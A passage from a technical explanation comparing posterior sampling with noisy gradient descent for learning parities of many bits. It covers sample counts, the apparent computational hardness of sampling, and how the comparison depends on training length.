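| Mean-field noisy gradient descent | d | exponential in d in the known guarantee |
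| Trying every parity of k bits | k · log d | about d^k candidates |

On parities of many bits, sampling therefore needs fewer examples, but nobody appears to have shown how to sample from the mean-field posterior in polynomial time. G&C can't, because it needs about e^(sN) draws. Noisy gradient descent is a standard way of sampling from a posterior, but Shoshani and Shamir's result suggests that it would also take exponentially long. A fast sampler that tolerated even a small share of wrong labels would solve a problem that researchers believe has no fast solution, according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

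The comparison also depends on how long gradient descent runs. If noisy gradient descent runs long enough, it approaches the distribution that the sampler is meant to draw from, and the difference between the two methods' results disappears. Sampling's advantage on these parities is therefore over training runs of practical length.
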